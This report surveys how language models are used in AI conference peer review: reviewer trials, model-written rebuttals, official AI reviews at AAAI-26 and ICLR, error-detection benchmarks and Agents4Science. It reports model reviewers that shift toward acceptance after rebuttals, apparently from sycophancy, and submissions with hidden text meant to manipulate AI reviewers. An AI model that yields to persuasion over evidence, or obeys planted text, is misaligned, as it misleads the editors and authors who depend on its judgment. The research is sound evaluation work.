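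It also treats the 12.8-point gap as exact. Pangram checked 500 reviews from each group, so the true gap could be from about 7 to 19 points. If it were 7 points, the interval would extend to about one point in either direction.

The second assumption matters most, because Pangram can't detect when a reviewer asks a model to explain a proof, and it often misses polishing. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive rule had used a model in some way, compared with 22.5% under the ban. Dividing by that 69-point gap shrinks the interval to about a tenth of a point either way. The gap was probably smaller in the trial, since many of the surveyed reviewers had chosen their rule. Still, a large average effect on scores across all kinds of model use seems unlikely. The possible half-point effect concerns heavier use that leaves traces in the text.

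The comparison between papers puts a tighter limit on the effect on scores, but it may be biased. Its confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from about −0.02 to 0.05, and the gap in human-written reviews was larger, at 21.8 percentage points. The same division therefore allows an increase of at most about a quarter of a point. But switching a paper to the ban also changed who could review it, because people who had asked for the permissive rule were no longer available. If they are harsher or kinder than other reviewers for reasons unrelated to models, that difference could cancel out part of the models' effect. The comparison within papers avoids this problem, although it covers only reviewers who were willing to follow either rule.

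In the trial, the choice between these two rules hardly affected which papers the conference accepted, which is some reassurance for a conference that has to pick one. The trial provides much less evidence about whether a review written largely by a model is as demanding as one written by a person.

To find that out, researchers would need to control model use more directly. In 2026, NeurIPS began an experiment that randomly assigns volunteers to review without a model, with open-ended help from one, or with help in a fixed structure. Kim and colleagues suggest that a conference that provides the model itself could record what reviewers ask it, with their consent. The conference would then have a record of use instead of guesses based on a review's wording, though reviewers could still use another model that the conference doesn't record.

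## Author rebuttals written with models

ICML's trial varied whether reviewers could use a model, but authors can also use one to write their rebuttals. A model can produce a polite, point-by-point reply in minutes.

### What a rebuttal can change

ICLR's reviewing website shows only final scores, so Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, saved the scores for 2024 and 2025 as soon as the reviews came out and compared them with the scores after the discussion. Reviewers kept their score in 81% of reviews in 2024 and 75% in 2025. About 1% of scores fell each year, and the rest rose.

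Most papers have four reviews, so these changes still affected many papers. In 2025 the average score rose for about half of them. ICLR accepted 56% of those papers, compared with 8% of the papers whose average stayed the same. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which crosses the acceptance threshold. Kargaran and colleagues ranked papers by score before and after the discussion, and found that nearly a fifth of those that started in the top 30% (roughly the share that ICLR accepts) had dropped out of it. A paper can fall in the ranking even if its own scores don't change, because other papers' scores rise.

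Rebuttals don't account for all of these changes. Reviewers also read each other's reviews, and the other reviewers' scores were among the best predictors of a change. Still, reviewers seldom revise their reviews when authors send no rebuttal; *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) put the chance at 2.82%. The discussion may affect few acceptance decisions. At the language processing conference ACL in 2018, 13% of scores changed, but this probably affected acceptance for only 6.6% of papers, according to *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023).

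Kargaran and colleagues also had GPT-4o label authors' rebuttal strategies in a sample of 4,000 papers. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, as was agreeing or disagreeing with the reviewer without elaboration. Vague or evasive replies were associated with unchanged scores. These associations were weak and varied from run to run, and the reviewer's initial score mattered much more.

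### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to show how many authors write rebuttals with models, or whether doing so raises their scores. A first estimate is possible because ICLR publishes its rebuttals, Kargaran and colleagues released data on score changes, and Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method could be adapted to rebuttals. But such a study would have the same weakness as the early studies of reviews, since authors who use a model may also have weaker papers or less time.

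There is no good evidence on whether model-written rebuttals thank reviewers and concede points more than they answer criticisms. Human authors were already writing rebuttals like that before ChatGPT. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) compared replies that preceded a higher score with replies that preceded a lower one. Both kinds thanked the reviewer and promised revisions, but only the successful ones pointed to particular lines and tables in the paper. The weakest replies were usually polite and admitted the fault without explaining how the authors would fix it. They were also shorter, averaging 53 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 90 for the strong ones. Length is now a less reliable sign of quality, because a model can make an empty reply as long as a good one.

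Promises are a particular problem because the conference decides on a paper before the final version exists. If a reviewer objects that a safety paper tested its monitor only against crude sabotage, the authors can run a harder test, or promise one and get the higher score anyway. In the sample that Kargaran and colleagues labeled, promises of future work had at most a weak association with higher scores. Nobody appears to have measured whether authors who use a model make more such promises or keep fewer.

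Some complaints about model-written rebuttals come from people building tools to write better ones. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, write that ordinary models struggle with long papers and often fail to address the reviewer's point. Their system splits a review into separate concerns, finds relevant passages in the paper, and plans and writes a response to each concern. They report that its rebuttals are better than the average human one, even with a fairly small model. He and Lyu (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, write that existing systems mostly imitate the surface features of rebuttals. They trained a model to infer the reviewer's state of mind, choose a strategy of persuasion and write the rebuttal to fit, and scored it partly with an evaluator built to match human preferences. Neither complaint is based on measurements of the rebuttals authors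 submit.

A persuasive reply may still be wrong, and the way these tools are trained only partly guards against that. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards its rebuttal model for writing replies that resemble real authors' replies, follow the expected structure and cite only papers returned by the model's own searches. These rewards should prevent invented references, but they don't test whether a cited paper supports the argument or whether the authors will do what the reply promises. The tool in *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) is more cautious. When a reviewer's objection calls for a new experiment, it gives the authors a list of work to do instead of generating results. The only evidence that this reduces overcommitment is a few worked examples.

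### "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known reply written largely by a model responded to a paper rather than to a reviewer. In June 2025, researchers at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) on four kinds of puzzle. Accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles got larger, and the researchers argued that the models might be reaching a fundamental limit.

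Within days Alex Lawsen had posted a reply on arXiv that credited Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author under the name "C. Opus". Lawsen supplied the main idea and ran the experiments, while Claude did most of the writing. A revised version removed Claude's name because arXiv doesn't allow models as authors. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

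- The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of N disks between pegs, takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. A model that has to list them all may run out of room.
- A river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people in a boat that holds three, so the models had failed at something impossible.
- Models did very well on a 15-disk tower when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves. He ran too few trials to give a reliable figure.

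The first objection contained the most serious error. The original version assumed that a model repeats the whole list of moves at every step, when models write it only once. At ten tokens per move, repeating the list would take about 5 × (2ᴺ)² tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, which would have explained much of the collapse. Writing the list once takes about 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens, which leaves room for 12 disks. Most of the models had failed before nine disks, which takes only about 5,100 tokens. The revised reply acknowledges the arithmetic error but keeps the conclusion, arguing that the models chose to stop early.

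Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organization METR, found some support for this. In the LessWrong post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan describes repeating the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nine or more disks, the model wrote that listing the moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong answer without working through the steps.

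According to a footnote in the revised version, a human commenter, not Claude, suggested the bad assumption after reading a draft in which Claude's section had assumed that the list appears only once.

The original version also stated that it used five tokens per move, but its formula used ten. Chan pointed out that it made uncited claims about the computational difficulty of two puzzles, and that one of these claims seemed plainly false. Even the revised version gives the Apple paper an arXiv number from January 2025, five months before the paper appeared. The river-crossing objection is uncertain too. The Apple paper's main text gives a boat capacity of three, but a commenter on Chan's post noticed that its appendix could mean a larger boat for the larger puzzles, and Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading.

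The reply still went viral. Chan had linked to it as one of several critiques of the Apple paper, and later added a note calling it "quite sloppy". Lawsen then explained that it had been a joke and called its spread "kind of scary", as The Decoder reported. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still sharing the reply as a real refutation. Marcus had publicly defended the Apple paper, so he was a party to the dispute.

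Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's later account. Lawsen had meant the reply as obvious satire, but a researcher told him that conferences regularly received submissions of about this quality for review. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," he wrote. The researcher's remark is an anecdote and doesn't show how common such submissions are. But the reply would have been hard to review, because it mixed reasonable objections with a wrong calculation in the same confident prose. Readers found the mistakes by comparing the formula with what the models had written and by checking the puzzles against the literature. Conference reviewers rarely have time for that during a discussion period.

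### An AI arbitrator

In February 2025 Allen-Zhu and Xu proposed giving that job to a model. Under their protocol, called DOGE, the reviewer and the author stop trying to convince each other and each try to convince an AI arbitrator. They rank the tasks involved by difficulty:

| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 | Write the paper |
| 3 | Review it |
| 2 | Audit a review for mistakes |
| 1 | Judge a dispute after both sides have argued their case |

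They argue that the leading models could already do the level 1 task reliably and were close to level 2, even though the models couldn't yet write a full expert review. The idea is plausible for factual disputes. If a reviewer complains that a paper lacks a comparison with an earlier method, and the author names the table that contains it, the arbitrator only has to check that table.

Most complexity theorists believe that a checker with limited computing power can verify far more by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover than by reading a fixed proof. But the questioning is reliable only if the prover can't predict the questions and the mathematics exposes a false answer with high probability. An arbitrator reading two pieces of prose has neither safeguard, and may side with the better writer.

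Allen-Zhu and Xu tested the idea on the reviews of a real paper that ICLR rejected in 2025. The models could follow the exchange and pick out factual errors. This shows that an arbitrator can be useful in one dispute, but we can't estimate an error rate from a single case. If the author was right, a model that always sides with authors would have passed the same test. A fair test would need many disputes that independent experts had already settled, including plenty in which the author was wrong. Disputes about whether a result is new or important would be hard to include, because experts often disagree about them.

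### Models that give way

One experiment suggests that model reviewers are at real risk of siding with authors. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b review 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers in several roles, such as a "theorist" who cares about formal rigor and an "empiricist" who cares about experiments. A model playing the author then read the reviews and wrote a rebuttal, and the reviewers gave a new verdict. The table compares their verdicts with and without the rebuttal.

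| Reviewer style | Would accept, among papers ICLR accepted | Would accept, among papers ICLR rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 76.0% → 88.0% | 31.6% → 55.5% |
| Pedagogical | 48.7% → 76.3% | 11.2% → 50.2% |
| Empiricist | 45.4% → 73.5% | 12.9% → 51.5% |

These percentages assume that Sahu and colleagues mislabeled the columns they come from. The study labels them as false positive and false negative rates, but reviewers with error rates that high would be wrong about most papers, and the study reports an accuracy of around 70% for these three reviewers. The numbers fit the study's other results if the columns instead show the shares of accepted and rejected papers that each reviewer judged correctly. Under either reading, the model reviewers accepted many more bad papers after reading a rebuttal.

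The reviewers also became worse at telling good papers from bad. Without the rebuttal, the empiricist's acceptance rate was 32.5 percentage points higher for papers that ICLR had accepted than for those it had rejected, but with the rebuttal the difference was 22 points. The model playing the author could offer to release code or add experiments but could not run any, so the reviewers were responding to explanations and promises.

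Human reviewers seem harder to persuade, although the comparison is rough. At ICLR in 2025, they raised 23% of their scores, and many of those increases didn't turn a rejection into an acceptance. By contrast, the empiricist's acceptance rate for rejected papers rose by almost 39 percentage points.

Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy but did not test for it directly, for example by showing the reviewers a rebuttal with no content or a second message arguing for rejection. Some of the shift toward acceptance may have been justified, since a good rebuttal can clear up a misunderstanding. gpt-oss-120b is also an older model and may be easier to sway than current ones.

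The DOGE arbitrator would hear from both the reviewer and the author, and it would have no earlier verdict of its own to abandon. That might make it harder to mislead, or it might favor whoever writes last. Researchers could test this by giving an arbitrator the same dispute twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time, and then again with a deliberately false rebuttal.

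## Official AI reviews and reviewer feedback: AAAI-26 and ICLR 2025

Two conferences have given language models an official role in reviewing and published data on the results. At AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a model reviewed every main-track paper that reached full review. At ICLR 2025, a model commented privately on the human reviews rather than reviewing papers itself.

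### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits for its models.

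Each AI review was labeled as such and gave no score or recommendation. It appeared in the first of two rounds, alongside at least two human reviews, and did not replace any of them. Senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers advanced to the second round. Only authors whose papers advanced could reply to their reviews, including the AI one, so a mistake in an AI review could count against a paper before its authors could point it out.

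The system ran OpenAI's GPT-5 through a fixed series of steps:

1. Software converted each PDF into text that preserved the equations and tables, because the model had misread both when it had only the PDF. The model then received both versions.
2. The model examined the paper in five stages, called story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The story stage covered the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supported the main claim. The model could run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage.
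3. It combined its findings into a draft, reread the draft against the paper to look for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version.
4. A second model searched the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and the organizers read the ones it flagged.

In the significance stage, the model had instructions to compare each paper only with published work and disregard preprints. This rule suits alignment research poorly because much of it first appears on arXiv or LessWrong, so the system could credit a safety paper with an idea that someone else had already posted there.

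Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews through GPTZero's checker and looked up the ten it did not clear. They found one error, a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

### What the survey measured

The organizers invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated AI reviews higher on six of nine qualities, with the largest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three, they thought AI reviews were worse than human ones at overemphasizing minor issues, containing technical errors and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

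Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

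Respondents were self-selected and rated fewer than 9% of the AI reviews. Committee members supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews. If authors rate more harshly than committee members, the pooled averages make AI reviews look better than they should. When Biswas and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, they found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. That may partly be because an AI review could not recommend rejecting their paper.

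Even a perfectly representative survey would not have measured the accuracy of the reviews. A committee member who has not checked a proof may be impressed by a mistaken objection to it, and an author who doesn't understand a flaw may dismiss a correct objection. The respondents also knew which reviews a model had written.

A review's length can also affect its rating, and may have done so in Kim and colleagues' trial. In the NeurIPS experiment, padding reviews raised their average rating from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale. GPT-5 writes very long reviews, averaging 3,447 words for ICLR 2026 papers in the tests reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. Some AAAI respondents complained about the length of the AI reviews, but it may well have helped the reviews seem thorough.

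### The ICLR 2025 feedback experiment

ICLR had tried a more modest use of models a year earlier, in autumn 2024. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that looked for three faults in reviews: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted suggestions. Further steps merged them, removed petty or inaccurate ones, and tested the result before the reviewer saw it. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

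One reviewer complained that a paper covered image classification but no other visual tasks. The tool suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word, so the authors had to answer questions a model had written about the reviewer's own objection.

Before reviewing began, Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews would be eligible for feedback. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews, and the tool sent suggestions on 18,946 of them. It rated most of the others good enough already, and the rest failed its automated tests.

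Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair because the 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but got no suggestions, most of which needed none. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all selected reviews. Selection therefore raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points, which is less than the study's 17 but still large.

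Reviews were selected at random, so we can be confident that selection caused the extra revisions. Selection also lengthened reviews by about 14 words on average, authors' rebuttals by 48 and reviewers' replies by 6. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer exchanges as a sign of greater engagement, but the added length could also mean that the reviewers asked for more.

The randomized experiment doesn't show that reviews became more accurate or decisions improved. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, this fits the tool's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against a paper.

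The most favorable result came from outside the randomized comparison. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these reviews from those whose writers received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore applies to reviewers who took most of the advice, whereas reviewers across the whole experiment adopted fewer than one in five suggestions. Thakkar and colleagues did not run the same test on reviews that the control group revised unprompted, which may also have improved.

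The tool also did little to find errors in papers. Its designers did not want it to add new criticisms, and it seldom pointed out misunderstandings because it had to support each such comment with a direct quotation from the paper. A reviewer who missed a flaw in a safety paper's test for deception would not have learned about it from this tool.

### Whether model reviewers find real errors

One way to measure accuracy more directly is to have experts judge each criticism separately. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists did this for reviews of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers, which could consult the papers' code and outside literature, raised significant problems more often than even the best human reviewer of a paper, but their criticisms were correct less often. The scientists also compared whole reviews and judged GPT-5.2's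 to be at least as good as the top-rated human review for 48.6% of papers. That figure alone does not show that the model's individual criticisms were less reliable.

King and Worthington (2026) are more enthusiastic, reporting in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had considered the human reviews unusually good. They also cite two smaller journal studies with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

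Comparing reviews with each other can't reveal errors that all of them missed, so researchers plant errors in papers and count how many a model finds.

Biswas and colleagues tested their own system this way. They had a model make 783 harmful changes to 120 papers from the previous year's AAAI conference, one change at a time. GPT-5 caught 42.9% of the errors when given a single prompt asking for a review, and the full AAAI system caught 63.9%. The full system did best on correctness (76.4%) and worst on significance (44.8%). The significance stage alone had caught 53.3% of the significance errors, so the final review left out some of the problems that stage had found.

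Two people inspected a sample of 35 of these errors and agreed that 22 were real problems a reviewer should raise and that nine were too minor to mention. The test included no human reviewers for comparison and did not measure how often the system flagged something that was fine. The original papers were already public, so the model may have detected some of the changes because it had memorized the originals.

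*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that avoids some of these problems. It uses 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models tested. There are four copies of each paper, one clean and three that generally contain four inserted errors each: a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a more general fault, such as an abstract that contradicts the text. The 357 errors range from subtle to blatant. A panel of three models decided whether each review had identified them.

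The table shows the percentage of errors in the machine learning papers that some of the twelve systems found. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt was 978 lines long. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, combines several models with tools for checking mathematics, numbers and citations.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
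|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 57.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Skepthical | 53.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 57.8 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 28.9 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 13.3 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 0.0 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 28.9 | 11.1 |

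A good model with careful instructions can find most errors of this kind, including many subtle ones. A hurried reviewer who pastes in a PDF and asks for a review will get results closer to those in the lower rows, and the area chair can't tell which model or prompt produced the review. Small models trained specifically on conference reviews did far worse than any of these, finding fewer than 3% of the errors, presumably because they had learned to imitate the style of reviews.

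Giving a model tools did not help unless the prompt also told it what to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the same tools with both prompts, but found 34.4% of the errors in the machine learning papers with the short prompt and 73.3% with the detailed one. In the astrophysics runs, which Zubeldia and colleagues examined closely, the agent wrote 21 Python scripts to check the papers when given the detailed prompt and none when given the short one.

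The citation column is relevant to citation padding because the errors it counts include real papers cited for claims they do not support. Skepthical was the only system required to open the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. That advantage disappeared in machine learning, apparently because much of the literature was already in the models' training data. Safety papers published after training would not be in that data, so checking citations to recent work still requires opening the source.

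On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. When the stronger systems raised them about machine learning papers, 67% were wrong, so an area chair should be slow to reject a paper because a model reports a flaw in a proof. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which of these objections were false, which may have made Skepthical's error rate look lower than it was. A person checked the panel's verdicts on detected errors for only one paper.

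The benchmark excludes questions about whether a paper's experiments are adequate or lack a necessary control, because people seldom agree on the answers. These questions are often the ones that matter for a safety claim. For example, a paper that tests its monitor only against crude sabotage may report every number correctly and still not show that the monitor catches subtler sabotage.

### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

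Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, came closer to that kind of problem. On their definition, a paper is sound if its methods can plausibly produce its results, its results support its conclusions, and its conclusions together support its findings. They took nearly 150 papers from leading AI and language processing conferences and had a model break one of these links at a time, in three ways:

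- It changed a finding so that it went beyond the conclusions, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition.
- It added a claim to a conclusion that no experiment supported. In one paper, a 5% improvement gained "an even greater improvement of 7%" that nobody had measured.
- It weakened or reversed a result and left the conclusion alone.

In a safety paper, the first kind of edit might turn "the monitor catches most crude sabotage attempts" into "the monitor catches most sabotage attempts".

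Automatic reviewers then assessed the original and altered versions. Dycke and Gurevych compared the scores, the share of positive statements and the attention given to soundness. If the reviewers had noticed the faults and taken them seriously, the reviews of the altered papers should have been more negative on average, but the faults had no significant effect.

This seems to contradict the high detection rates in the newer benchmark, but Dycke and Gurevych tested older systems, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The two studies also measured different things. Zubeldia and colleagues counted an error as found if the review mentioned it, whereas Dycke and Gurevych looked for a change in the review as a whole. A model can list a fatal flaw as the ninth of fifteen points and still recommend acceptance. In *BadScientist* (2025), model reviewers raised concerns about the integrity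 of fabricated papers but still gave them acceptable scores. An area chair is therefore better off reading a model's individual criticisms than relying on its score, so AAAI's decision to leave scores out looks sensible.

Harsher models would not necessarily solve the problem. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Three quarters of the reviews called for major revision or rejection, but the share ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. When Hamroun planted one serious methodological or statistical flaw in each article, each model caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Some of the published articles may have deserved the criticism, but a model that asks for major revisions every time doesn't help an editor tell sound papers from flawed ones.

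### Reviewing the same paper twice

A model can also give the same paper different scores each time it reviews it. In the news article *56.5% Score Drift*, Voss (2026) reports that Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models each review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

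Voss treats this as a failure at the most basic task of a reviewer. That is too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If a model gives its usual score with probability *q* each time, and *q* is the same for every paper, then

*q*¹⁰ = 0.565, so *q* ≈ 0.94.

On that assumption, a single run would give the usual score about 94% of the time. The true average is probably somewhat lower, since some papers are harder to score than others. Leysen and colleagues found that repeat reviews by the same model differed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and its settings.

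Human reviewers of the same paper disagree far more than a model whose score changes by one point when it reviews a paper twice. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because the human figure compares different people, not one person reviewing twice.

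The choice of model matters more than the variation within one model's ratings. In Leysen and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the strict models, rated 7% of the papers a weak accept or better, compared with 96% for the generous Gemini 3.8 Flash. The form of the question also matters. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found that ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra distinguished accepted ICLR 2026 papers from rejected ones no better than chance. When the same models assigned percentiles instead, they placed the accepted paper higher in 66% and 72% of pairs.

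A consistent score can still be uninformative. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working on open research problems, used models to grade the agents' work against a set of requirements. GPT-6 Astra gave each submission the same verdict on the first two requirements in all four runs, partly because it graded every submission as not meeting them.

### Panels of models

A conference could use several models, at a few cents per review, to catch errors that one model misses. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different companies on 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as human reviewers agreed with each other. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people would, because the models' scoring errors were two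 to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

A standard formula shows why correlation is so costly. If *n* equally good reviewers make errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, that comes to about 2.6. Adding more reviewers of the same kind could never raise it above 3.3.

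The eight models together also missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Human reviewers are sometimes wrong, so not all of these were real faults, but the result is fairly direct evidence that the models share blind spots. Mueller also simulated the later stages of review, including rebuttals and discussion, and found that the models changed their scores together and kept their shared errors. None of six remedies, which included choosing more varied models and discouraging conformity, both made the models' judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

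## A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers: Agents4Science 2025

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, required an AI system as the main author of every paper. Language models did the entire first round of reviewing, whereas people still scored every paper at AAAI-26. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organized Agents4Science. Most journals and conferences don't allow AI authors, and the organizers thought this led researchers to hide how much they used AI. They wanted a public test of what AI systems would write and how well models would review it.

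In Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems* (2025), Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called the idea "at best, an amusing curiosity". The Agents4Science organizers were modest in their own claims, and told authors in advance that they expected AI reviewers to miss errors and wanted to study them.

### From 315 submissions to 48 papers

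The organizers describe the review process in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). They received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 that were incomplete. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reviewed the remaining 253, using the NeurIPS guidelines and a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews. The organizers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers. Authors could not write a rebuttal.

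About 64% of the complete submissions were on AI and machine learning, but there is no separate figure for safety papers. An automated scan found two papers with hidden text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

Experts reviewed only the papers that the models had already approved. The results therefore give some idea of how often the models' reviews were too favorable, but not of how many good papers the models rejected among the other 174.

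### Calibrating the reviewers on ICLR papers

To prepare the reviewers, Bianchi and colleagues had the models score anonymized papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, for which they had the original scores and decisions. They kept rewriting the instructions to raise the correlation between the models' scores and the average human scores. All three models received the same final instructions. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), written by an entrant, gives a slightly different account in which the models learned from sample reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025.

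Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it ignores their level. If people score three papers 2, 3 and 4 and a model scores them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is perfect, even though the model is two points too high every time. Tuning a very generous model reviewer for correlation with human scores could therefore leave it just as generous.

Bianchi and colleagues don't report how high the correlation became, or whether they tested the final instructions on papers they had set aside. ICLR papers also didn't fully represent the submissions to Agents4Science. *Science or Slop?* (2026), which matched 247 of those submissions with human-written papers, found that 62 covered topics that rarely appear at ICLR, such as astronomy, medicine and finance.

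All of the ICLR papers were also submissions to a conference for human authors, and models can review such papers fairly well. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) tested a reviewer built on OpenAI's o4-mini against past ICLR decisions and reports a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) of 69%, compared with 66% for people. But an AI system's paper can be fluent and well organized and still report experiments that don't support its claims, and a reviewer that learned from human papers may take the good writing as a sign of good work.

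### The same papers, three different verdicts

The three models gave very different scores to the same papers:

| Reviewer | Average score (253 papers) | Average distance from the human expert's score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.48, which is high for peer review. *The AI Scientist* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.14 between two human reviewers of the same ICLR 2022 paper. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because reviewers agree more easily when papers vary widely in quality, as they may have at a conference open to any AI-written work. Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

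The blog post *can ai replace human paper reviewers* reanalyzed the public reviews and concluded that the three models "wildly disagree". Both descriptions can be right, because the models agreed moderately on which papers were better but hardly at all on how good a typical paper was.

With a cutoff of 4.0, that second disagreement matters a great deal. A paper that received exactly the average score from each model would pass if Gemini were the only reviewer and fail if either of the others were. With all three it would average about 3.2 and fail. Replacing Gemini with a second reviewer as strict as GPT-5 would lower the average paper's score by

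(4.23 − 2.30) / 3 ≈ 0.64.

A drop of that size would push papers with averages of 4.0 or 4.33 below the cutoff. If a second reviewer that gave scores as high as Gemini's replaced GPT-5, papers that averaged 3.67 would rise above the cutoff.

Agents4Science avoided the worst form of this problem by having the same three models review every paper. A model that adds a point to every score changes how many papers pass a fixed cutoff, but not their order. The organizers could have corrected for such a model by ranking the papers and sending the top 79 to the experts. An ordinary conference can't make this correction when its reviewers privately consult whichever model they like. One paper's reviewer may use a strict model and another's a lenient one, and the area chair sees only the scores.

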